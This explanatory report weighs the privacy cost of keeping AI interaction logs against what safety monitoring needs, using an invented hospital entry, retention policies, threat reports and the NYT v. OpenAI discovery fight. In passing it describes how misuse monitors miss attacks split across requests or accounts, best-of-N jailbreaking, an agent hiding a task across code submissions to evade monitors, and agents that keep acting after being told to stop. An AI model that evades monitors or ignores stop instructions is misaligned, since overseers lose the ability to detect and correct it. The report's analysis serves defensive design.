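# The privacy cost of logging AI interactions for safety monitoring

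## What an AI interaction log contains and why it is kept

Organisations that run AI systems usually keep interaction logs, which contain prompts (the text a user submits), outputs, tool calls (requests that the AI system sends to other software, such as a database search) and files, with metadata such as the account, the time and the scores of automated classifiers. Developers and deployers keep these logs partly for safety monitoring, which means examining a deployed system's use and behaviour to find misuse, malfunction or unauthorised action. Without a log, an investigator who hears on Friday that an assistant gave dangerous advice on Monday has no record of the conversation to examine. But people write to AI systems about their illnesses, debts and families, and they paste in other people's letters. The privacy cost of logging is that anyone who reads or steals the log can see this information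 about users and others.

### One entry from a hospital

Here is an invented entry from an assistant that answers doctors' questions about patients' records. The user is a neurologist, Dr Osei.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | Wednesday 14 October 2026, 22:47 |
| Account | r.osei, neurology |
| Conversation ID | c-81f3 |
| Prompt | "Draft a discharge letter for Tomasz Wierzba, 58, from Hollin Bridge, record 4471902. His daughter Ania (07700 900142) says he hides his falls. She has decided not to be tested herself." |
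| Attached file | Referral letter from the family doctor, with the patient's health-service number and mobile number, and the doctor's own name, telephone number and email address |
| Tool calls | Search of record 4471902 for "genetic test"; result: Huntington's disease, confirmed March 2026 |
| Output | Draft letter with the diagnosis, the medication and the daughter's account of the falls |
| Classifier scores | Self-harm 0.31; unsupported medical claim 0.12; account misuse 0.04 |

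A reviewer who suspects a mistake in the letter needs most of these fields. The prompt shows what Osei asked for, and the output is what Osei read. The tool calls show which record the assistant opened, so the quickest way to check whether it opened the wrong patient's chart is to compare the number there with the number in the prompt. The reviewer also needs the attached file, a letter from the family doctor, because the assistant may have copied an error from it. The doctor wrote that file for a colleague and presumably never thought of a software log.

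Though less striking than a genetic diagnosis, the account and the time show that one doctor was working at 22:47, and a few months of such entries would give an employer a fair picture of that doctor's hours and habits. The classifier scores are automated estimates of how likely an exchange is to belong to some category. The self-harm score of 0.31, perhaps based on the line about hidden falls, is an estimate about a man who wrote none of the exchange.

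Engineers have standard names for nearly all these fields. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, lists separate fields for input messages, output messages, tool arguments, tool results, conversation IDs and evaluation scores. Its notes warn that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool arguments and results may be sensitive. The conversation ID has no such warning, though it links separate messages to the same conversation.

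Only Osei used the assistant, but the entry also describes Tomasz Wierzba, his family doctor and his daughter, Ania, who may have the most to lose. Huntington's disease is hereditary and fatal, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The entry therefore reveals Ania's risk, and it also records her decision not to find out whether she inherited the disease.

Medical AI logs are designed to cover patients as well as users. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record with nine fields, including one for the user and a separate one for the "target", the person or thing the model's output concerns. In the paper's New York pilot, a model that predicts missed appointments generated 2.9 million records about 791,319 patients. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*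 (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant called Scout at Duke University's health system had 2,635 users and involved 37,002 patient records, about fourteen for every user.

Consumer chatbots also collect information about third parties, though less systematically. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and reports that one in seven of those about symptoms or a specific condition concerned somebody else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models handle information about several people at once, describes a journalist who gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's details to get help with an article. The people in those messages had no chance to agree to logging, as a user can.

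### What changes when the system is an agent

A chat log grows mainly from what the person types or uploads. An agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, also adds material that it fetches itself. Suppose Osei's assistant could use the hospital's email and operate a computer, and Osei asked it in one line to find the referral letter and send the reply. The log might then hold a page of search results from the mailbox, several of them about other patients, a screenshot of the ward list that happened to be open, and the password or access token the agent used to log in.

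For *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) searched the logs of 45 real sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. They found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records across 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts. Another 654 were the agents' own messages and 628 were tool arguments, because the agents repeated secrets in what they wrote and passed them into commands. A filter on the user's prompts alone would therefore have missed 1,282 of the records. Data from one developer cannot give a general rate, and the 1,326 records include weak pattern matches (208 were high-confidence, from five distinct tokens).

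The two kinds of log are becoming harder to distinguish. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association, that a chatbot with memory searches past conversations and inserts the matches into the current one, out of the user's sight. A full log may include those insertions and the model's intermediate reasoning, which a rule covering only "inputs and outputs" would leave out.

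Investigators want the extra material because, when several agents fail at a task, someone has to find the step that went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a 2026 benchmark for finding that step, treats each step's inputs and outputs as essential evidence. It also acknowledges that such traces can expose private information. The benchmark's own traces came from controlled runs on public test tasks so that no real user appeared in them, an option that a hospital does not have.

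A bigger log does not always show who was responsible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data. Keeping everything would not supply that missing information, and it would expose credentials and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them.

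### Safety logs, product state and training data

Osei's exchange could be stored in three places at once. The hospital or its supplier may keep it in a safety log. The product may keep it so that Osei can reopen the conversation later. A developer may also copy it into a collection of text for training future models. Each copy has its own purpose and deletion rules, and a promise about one rarely covers the other two.

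OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, distinguishes two kinds of stored data in the documentation for its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. "Abuse monitoring logs" may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and OpenAI keeps them to enforce its policies. "Application state" is data that a feature stores in order to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. Since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, but it may still keep a customer's prompts in abuse monitoring logs and files as application state. Even zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to store a customer's prompts and outputs once it has processed a request, has stated exceptions, and some OpenAI features still store application state under it.

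For consumer products, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, users can keep new chats out of future training runs by opting out, but if the safety system flags a chat, the company may still keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

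One log sometimes serves several disclosed purposes. Scout's users at Duke acknowledged an agreement under which the hospital logs their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. Each run of a saved task leaves a record with its response and citations, and Yeh and colleagues report that these records served the safety purpose by helping to identify which users a defect might have affected. Product development is less clearly defined and could justify reading almost any entry.

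An operator can also set different collection rules for different kinds of data. The platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which runs scientific computing with AI agents, always collects usage figures for each user, such as token counts and the duration of tool calls. It collects prompt text and tool arguments only from users who opt in, and treats an unreadable setting as a refusal. This suits a facility trying to learn which agent actions succeed, but it would work badly for detecting misuse because an attacker would not opt in.

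### Identifiers, and what removing them achieves

A direct identifier is a detail that names or uniquely labels a person. Osei's entry contains ten: the patient's name, record number, health-service number and mobile number; the daughter's name and telephone number; the family doctor's name, telephone number and email address; and Osei's account name. A quasi-identifier is a detail that narrows down who someone is when combined with others, although it is not unique on its own. For example, millions of people are 58, but the combination of that age, Hollin Bridge and Huntington's disease may fit only one person.

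De-identification means removing or replacing identifiers in a record. It lowers the chance that someone can trace the person but doesn't rule it out. The scrubbing step that Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, for example, removes names, telephone numbers, addresses, government-issued numbers and financial details. It doesn't remove diagnoses, which a study of health questions needs, so a language model then replaces the user's words in each conversation with a short summary.

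Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes that whoever holds the key can link back to the person. If Tomasz Wierzba becomes P-17 in the prompt, the tool call and the output, a reviewer can still check that all three concern the same man, and the hospital can look him up if the letter turns out to be dangerous. Anonymisation goes further by changing the data so that nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. This entry might become "an assistant drafted a discharge letter for an adult with a neurological disease", which protects the family but is of little use for checking the letter. Re-identification means linking a de-identified record back to its subject. A neighbour who knows of one man with Huntington's disease in Hollin Bridge could do this if the record still included the diagnosis and the town.

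Recall and precision measure how well a tool finds identifiers. Recall is the share of the true identifiers that it finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are true identifiers. Suppose a tool marks twelve passages in Osei's entry. Nine are among the ten direct identifiers, and the other three are two drug names and the word "Huntington's", which looks like a surname. Recall is 9/10, or 90 per cent, and precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent. If the missed identifier is Ania's telephone number, a stranger can ring her. If the tool deletes the three false alarms, the reviewer can no longer check whether the letter had the diagnosis and the drugs right.

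### Detail, linkage and time

Monitoring works better when logs are more detailed, link entries to each other and cover a longer period, but each of these also increases the risk to the people recorded.

Links between log entries matter because some problems show only when someone examines several requests, sessions or accounts together. Finding such patterns is called cross-request detection. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. In June 2026, Anthropic cited the need for cross-request detection when it required 30 days of retention for its most capable models. It dropped the requirement less than three months later after business customers objected, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for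 Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported, but the detection problem remains. The links used to detect attackers also make it possible to combine a patient's town, employer and diagnosis from separate entries into one history.

Of the 45 coding sessions that Khan and K S studied, 19 lasted more than 24 hours, and the median gap between one session writing a file and another session reading it was 8.8 days. An investigator with a one-day log would often have been missing the earliest relevant records. A longer retention window (the time an operator keeps a record before deleting it) preserves those records, but it also means that a break-in would expose more people's records.

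Researchers have measured the trade-off over how much detail to log most directly. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in scripted agent workflows with synthetic customers. One faulty workflow returned 16 records from the wrong customer instead of 64 from the right one. A diagnostic program then read different versions of the log and proposed repairs. With the full log, it repaired all 190 workflows that had produced wrong output. After conventional redaction, whether by text pattern or by field deletion, it repaired 120, because it could no longer determine which customer the records belonged to. Customers could usually still be identified after redaction. A matching program that decoded leftover identifiers picked the right customer out of 32 candidates in 225 of 240 runs after pattern redaction, and in 221 after field deletion.

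Two other versions did much better. One replaced each customer's identifiers with codes that stayed consistent within a single run. The other, the comparison version, reported only whether the records belonged to the requested customer. Both allowed all 190 repairs, and the matching program identified nobody from either, though Xu and colleagues had written the codes for the same identifier formats that the matcher searched for. A second diagnostic program, written independently and tested on separate cases, fixed all 42 faults with the coded version and 39 with the comparison version. Neither version concealed the number of rows. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could name the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, as with all 15 versions of the log. Deleting selected counts from the comparison version stopped that attack, and the original diagnostic program still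 made every repair.

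## Deciding what the monitoring needs to see

A hospital needs very little data to have its assistant refuse a dangerous question, and can delete that data almost at once. But if it wants to find out in November why the assistant emailed the wrong patient in October, it needs a detailed record from several weeks earlier. An operator with one logging rule for every purpose therefore tends to keep whatever the most demanding task requires. The table below treats five monitoring tasks separately. Its retention periods are based on what each task involves and don't account for any legal duty to keep records longer or delete them sooner.

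| Monitoring task | Least data that suffices | Link to an account? | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a single harmful request | The prompt and draft output, with the earlier turns needed to understand them | No | Until the system has answered or refused |
| Detecting a pattern across requests | A score or topic label for each request, with its time | Yes, and sometimes links between accounts | As long as a campaign may last, often weeks |
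| Discovering unknown kinds of failure | The full text of a sample of conversations | Usually not | Until analysts have studied the sample |
| Reconstructing an agent incident | Messages, tool calls and results in order, with the permissions in force | Yes, to the task and to whoever authorised it | Longer than incidents usually take to come to light, then until the inquiry closes |
| Hearing an appeal | The flagged passages and their context, the rule applied and the classifier version | Yes | Until the time for appeals runs out or the appeal ends |

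### From one request to one agent run

A system blocks a request while it is still processing it. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Chat software usually sends the earlier turns with each new message, so a filter can read the conversation without a separate log. OpenAI runs such checks even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The exception to zero retention is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

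Discovering unknown failures is different because no one has yet written a classifier for them. Analysts have to read or summarise actual conversations, as Anthropic has done with Clio, a tool that groups conversations by subject. They rarely need to know who the users are, and they don't need every conversation. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of about 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Detecting a failure that develops over weeks, such as an assistant gradually encouraging one user's delusion, does require linking that user's conversations, but a code can replace the account name.

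Monitors need a longer record of an agent's actions because individual steps reveal little. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) compares four monitors and finds that all of them are better at catching malicious prompts than harmful computer use, probably because a single low-level action lacks the context that would make it look harmful.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) shows how far apart the important steps can be. In one example, an agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. The email brings in passwords, which the agent uses to log in. At message 67 it commits to mailing out the stolen data, and a tool call at message 68 sends it. An investigator who had only message 68 could see the theft but not how the user had led the agent to it.

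An alarm would not reliably come at the right point in the trace either. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, in which a language model had written the agent's later steps. They measured AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and 0.99 when the harmful instruction came from a tool result. But when the user had split up the goal, every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. Someone reconstructing an incident therefore needs the whole trace in order, even if a monitor correctly detected the harm.

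The trace also has to still exist when someone needs it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. By then, a log that kept records for only seven days would have lost those from when the access began.

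Appeals need a much narrower record. Suppose the hospital's monitor locks Dr Osei's account because the account opened sixty patients' charts in one night, and Osei replies that two colleagues were off sick. The person hearing the appeal needs the sixty log entries, the rule that triggered the lock and the version of the classifier, since a later version might have scored the entries differently. Osei's requests to the assistant during the rest of the month aren't relevant.

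### The argument for a retained window

Companies keep records on everyone because they need to detect patterns across requests and can't know in advance which accounts will matter. Anthropic cites state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking as examples in defending its 30-day rule.

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic adds that the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A monitor that analysed each interaction and then discarded it would miss the connection between them. Anthropic also points to stolen credentials. A thief's requests arrive under the customer's name, so the only sign of misuse may be a change from the customer's normal behaviour, which the monitor can detect only if it has kept some record of that behaviour.

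Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but still called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Its willingness to lose customers suggests that it believes this, but doesn't show how much keeping logs for 30 days improves detection.

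OpenAI starts from the same premise. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Someone defending the company could ask either question. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the examples of people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, groups that coordinate across accounts, and agents that continue to act after being told to stop. Detecting the last requires only a record of one task, perhaps a long one, not the account's history. The two companies have disagreed mainly about who should hold the text.

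Neither company's argument includes the share of misuse it catches with one, seven or 30 days of records, the figures that would help most in choosing a window. There appears to be no independent measurement either. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical detail of OpenAI's system was not public at the time of the August preview.

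The nearest research compares monitoring with and without a history. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors reading one prompt at a time struggled with tasks that an attacker had split up, and that defences with a history for each user were promising. But more history does not always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that simply received more history missed it, and the only one that caught it kept track of how suspicion was building up.

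### Cases from the threat reports

The companies' threat reports describe individual cases instead of giving rates. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning an online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, with headings that broadly followed the original plan. The status report would have looked suspicious by itself, but OpenAI needed the linked records from those two weeks to learn that its refusal had not stopped the operation.

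Links between requests matter more when each request is innocent on its own. Brown and colleagues retell a case from a 2025 threat report in which people used language models at each stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. A cover letter and a practice interview answer are both harmless, so the provider had to compare many sequences of requests to recognise the fraud. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included deceptive employment schemes among its ten cases, and the October edition reports the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. To recognise a returning group, a company has to keep some record of the previous encounter, perhaps for longer than 30 days, although a description of the group's methods may be enough.

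The longest set of cases is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Criminals who had broken into one organisation's systems took an AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using software that switched between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners.

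Anthropic also found a company whose dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

In some cases, the useful links between accounts came from metadata. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of their effort to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's models. To find such networks, Anthropic looks for irregular activity and examines account metadata. An AI provider can keep this metadata without keeping anyone's prompts, though doing so also reduces privacy.

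A platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, in regions where Anthropic offers no service, sent requests through a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide their content. Anthropic began investigating when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside the ZDR service, where they described researchers as customers who disliked being blocked. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the researchers kept reaching Claude through ZDR partners. Retained text might have shown Anthropic more of the researchers' work, but the quick return suggests that identifying and excluding the operator was at least as hard as reading the requests.

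Such searches can also intrude on other people's privacy. According to the same report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

These cases are good evidence that linked records help investigators, but weaker evidence for any particular retention period, because the companies selected the cases and seldom state how old the decisive records were. Only one case in Anthropic's report, an instance of model copying, involved the Fable or Mythos models for which Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule.

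### Forty slightly suspicious requests

The length of time that monitoring covers can matter a great deal. Suppose an account sends two slightly unusual requests a day for 20 days, and an attacker is 1.3 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each one. A single request is almost worthless as evidence. If the requests are independent, however, the factors multiply, and all 40 requests together give a factor of 1.3^40, or about 36,000. A seven-day window holds only 14 of the requests, which give a factor of about 39.

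If one account in a million belongs to an attacker, the odds that a given account does are about 1 to 1,000,000 before looking at any requests. Multiplying these odds by the factor gives the odds afterwards. The last row of the table assumes the account continues at the same rate.

| Window | Requests | Combined factor | Chance that the account is an attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14 | 39 | 1 in 25,000 |
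| 20 days | 40 | 36,000 | 1 in 29, or 3.5% |
| 30 days | 60 | 6.9 million | 87% |

The seven-day evidence is useless because a reviewer would have to read about 25,000 innocent people's records to find one attacker. The 20-day evidence could justify a closer look but not a ban, because about 28 of every 29 accounts with that score would belong to ordinary users. The odds that an account belongs to an attacker don't become even until the 53rd request, on day 27.

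These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the true ratio were 1.2 instead of 1.3, the 40 requests would give a factor of about 1,500. Independence is also doubtful, because a person working on one project sends many related requests. A security student writing an essay might easily send 40. If those requests amounted to eight independent pieces of evidence, the factor would be about 8, and three weeks of logging would have provided very little evidence.

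### Keeping the score and deleting the text

The operator doesn't need to keep the 40 prompts to do this calculation. When a request arrives, software can compute its ratio, add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total for the account, and delete the text. The natural logarithm of 1.3 is about 0.26, so the total after 40 requests is 10.5. Even odds correspond to a total of 13.8, the logarithm of a million. A request more typical of ordinary users has a ratio below 1 and reduces the total. If the operator wants evidence to expire after 30 days, it can store 30 daily subtotals and drop the oldest each morning.

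Score totals are still an unpleasant kind of personal data, because they record a suspicion about someone who may have done nothing wrong. But someone who stole them would not learn about Tomasz Wierzba's diagnosis or his daughter's decision.

A simple total can miss suspicious combinations of requests. In Houze's example, each question is fairly ordinary and might add almost nothing to the total, and only asking both is suspicious. A monitor could keep a topic label for each request and look for worrying pairs. *DeepContext* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach for single conversations. The detector keeps a compact numerical memory and updates it at every turn, so it can interpret each message in light of earlier ones. Either method retains more about the user than a single number does, but much less than storing the text would.

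The other weakness is that an attacker can split the evidence across accounts. If the 40 requests arrive through four stolen keys, each account's total reflects only ten of them, a factor of about 14, and the owners' ordinary requests lower the totals further. Keeping more text would not necessarily help. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a history helps against this kind of attack only if the provider can tell which requests belong to the same actor.

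A person who has to act on the score needs the text. They can't tell from a total of 10.5 whether they are looking at an attacker or a consultant hired to test a company's defences. Anthropic's investigators review the activity itself to understand what someone was doing, and Anthropic tells its customers that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Even research that works from summaries requires the text to be read first. Anthropic used a summary and a risk score for each account to study 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, but it had to produce those summaries from the accounts' activity.

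Text can also connect an account to events elsewhere, which a score cannot. OpenAI found that batches of comments generated in ChatGPT matched, word for word, posts by supposedly unrelated accounts on X and Telegram, which it could discover only because it had the outputs.

An appeal is hard to decide without the text, but the provider doesn't have to hold it. Under OpenAI's plan for ZDR customers, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who wants to appeal can check its own records and choose which to share. This should work for a bank with a security department, but less well for a customer that kept no records or shares only those that support its case. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali includes appeals and incidents among the challenges for systems that avoid routine human access. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure.

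Past scores are also hard to correct. Suppose the operator discovers that its classifier had mistaken a common type of homework question for a sign of attack. It can correct future scores, but a single total doesn't show how much of each account's score came from homework. Separate counts for each type of request would let the operator remove that type or change its weight. To find a type of misuse that the old classifier had never recognised, the operator would still need the original text to run a new classifier on. It would also need the text when a warning comes from outside. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after researchers sent it a tip. If no classifier had flagged the account, a score would have given the investigators almost no evidence.

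One compromise is to keep scores for every account but start keeping text only after an account's score reaches a threshold. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests similarly limiting any legally required monitoring to scans for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and deleting the collected data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves it.

Suppose the threshold in the 40-request example is a combined factor of 1,000. If the ratios are accurate, then by Ville's inequality the probability that an ordinary user's factor ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. With a million accounts, the operator would expect to keep text from no more than about 1,000 ordinary users. The attacker would cross the threshold with the 27th request, on day 14, and by day 20 a reviewer would have the last 14 requests to read. The text of the first 26 would be gone, including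 any that explained the purpose of the others.

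## Listing the harms that stored conversations can cause

Conversations that an operator stores for safety review can also reach people not involved in that review. A thief may copy them, or a contractor may send them to the wrong person. A court or a prosecutor may demand them. The operator may find a new use for them, or publish some of their text by mistake. The table gives an example of each.

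| Route | Case | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Breach or open database | Chat & Ask AI, 2026 | 300 million messages from more than 25 million users |
| Insider or contractor | A contractor's mistake at Anthropic | One file of customer data, sent to an outsider |
| Court order | *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, 2025–26 | 20 million chats, then another 88 million |
| Demand from the authorities | *Heppner*, 2026 | One person's exchanges with Claude |
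| Later reuse | OpenAI's Project Giraffe, 2023 | 78 million chats |
| Accidental publication | ChatGPT conversations in search engines, 2025 | Chats that users had shared with others |

Two of these examples fit only approximately, because the contractor's file apparently contained no conversations and *Heppner* was a dispute about confidentiality, not a police request for a company's log.

### Databases left open

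An independent researcher found that outsiders could read users' messages on Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app that claims more than 50 million users. Its makers had misconfigured Google Firebase, a platform for building mobile apps. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, people had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly, how to make methamphetamine and how to hack other apps, and some had asked it to write suicide notes. The researcher's totals, as given in Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), work out at about 12 messages per user, but even a single message can be as sensitive as a request for a suicide note.

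Chat & Ask AI connects its users to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so its database held an extra copy of what people had typed. Even if OpenAI or Anthropic had deleted its own records the same day, the app's users would have been no safer.

Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) reports that Vyro AI, which makes the apps ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx, also left a database server unprotected. The server exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*. The logs contained prompts and bearer tokens, which let whoever holds them act as a logged-in user.

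Vyro's server stored only several days of logs. But *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, in Today's General Counsel, reported that search engines had indexed the server as early as February, about seven months before the leak became news in September 2025. An attacker could also have used the tokens in the logs to take over accounts and read older chats, possibly going back much further than the logs did.

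### Leaks of customer details

A break-in at an AI company may not expose users' conversations. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reported that Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said its agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

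The case supports keeping conversations separate from ordinary business systems, though it doesn't test how well Anthropic protects the conversations themselves. Stolen contact details can also cause harm, because a thief who knows that a hospital uses an assistant and knows who manages the account can send that person a convincing fake message.

Customer data can leak without an attack. TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it suffered a data leak* describes a contractor who mistakenly sent a file of sensitive customer data to an unauthorised outsider. Anthropic called the leak an isolated human error and not a breach of its systems.

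Someone who reviews conversations could make the same mistake with a far more revealing file. Anthropic lets approved reviewers read flagged conversations through a process that records their access, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. That record would help identify who leaked a conversation, but only after the leak.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. Other publishers have since joined. ChatGPT's logs matter to the case because they show how often the chatbot repeats the publishers' articles. The logs also contain the conversations of millions of people who have no part in the dispute.

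In January 2025 the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs in the case, asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its logs. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the conversations that referred to their work. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." from then on (quoted in News Plaintiffs, 2026). A chat that a user deleted would still disappear from the account, but OpenAI had to keep a copy that it would normally have erased within 30 days.

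According to Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, the order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without Zero Data Retention (ZDR). It exempted Enterprise and Edu customers. ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their text. If Ania Wierzba had used a free account to ask about Huntington's disease that June and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep it. By contrast, her father's hospital could have avoided the order by buying a different service.

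OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order, and on 26 June he refused. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may have, but a person who deletes a question about a genetic disease more likely wants to keep it private.

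The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company continued to store a limited set of its April to September data because the Times still demanded it. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

By then the two sides were also fighting over how many conversations the publishers' lawyers could read. In May 2025 the Times had demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. By July the publishers were asking for 120 million. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI then offered 20 million de-identified chats, and that the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed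 instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work.

The new offer would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers would have had to rely on their opponent's search without being able to check what it missed. On 7 November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. She reasoned that even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In her view, three measures protected the users well enough: the cut from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order limiting what the parties could do with the material.

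Judge Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but the judge considered ChatGPT users' privacy interests weaker because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The law also did not require the court to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) records that a parallel order gave the same 20 million chats to the plaintiffs in a related class action.

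OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding those of business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Even a tiny sample of a log can include chats from a large share of its users. Suppose the pool contained 20 billion chats and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 chats in the pool would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of having at least one in the sample. Whether anyone could trace such a chat to its author depends on how well it was de-identified.

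OpenAI first handed over the chats on 15 December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for collecting evidence. The publishers complained that it still hid their own names and web addresses in many places, which made their articles harder to find.

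In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs. They dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop its models repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They also say that more than a million chats chosen for the 20 million chat sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that OpenAI substituted others. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* reports OpenAI's response that it would continue to defend its users' privacy. If the allegation is true, the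 publishers lost evidence because OpenAI deleted some users' chats, as it had promised them.

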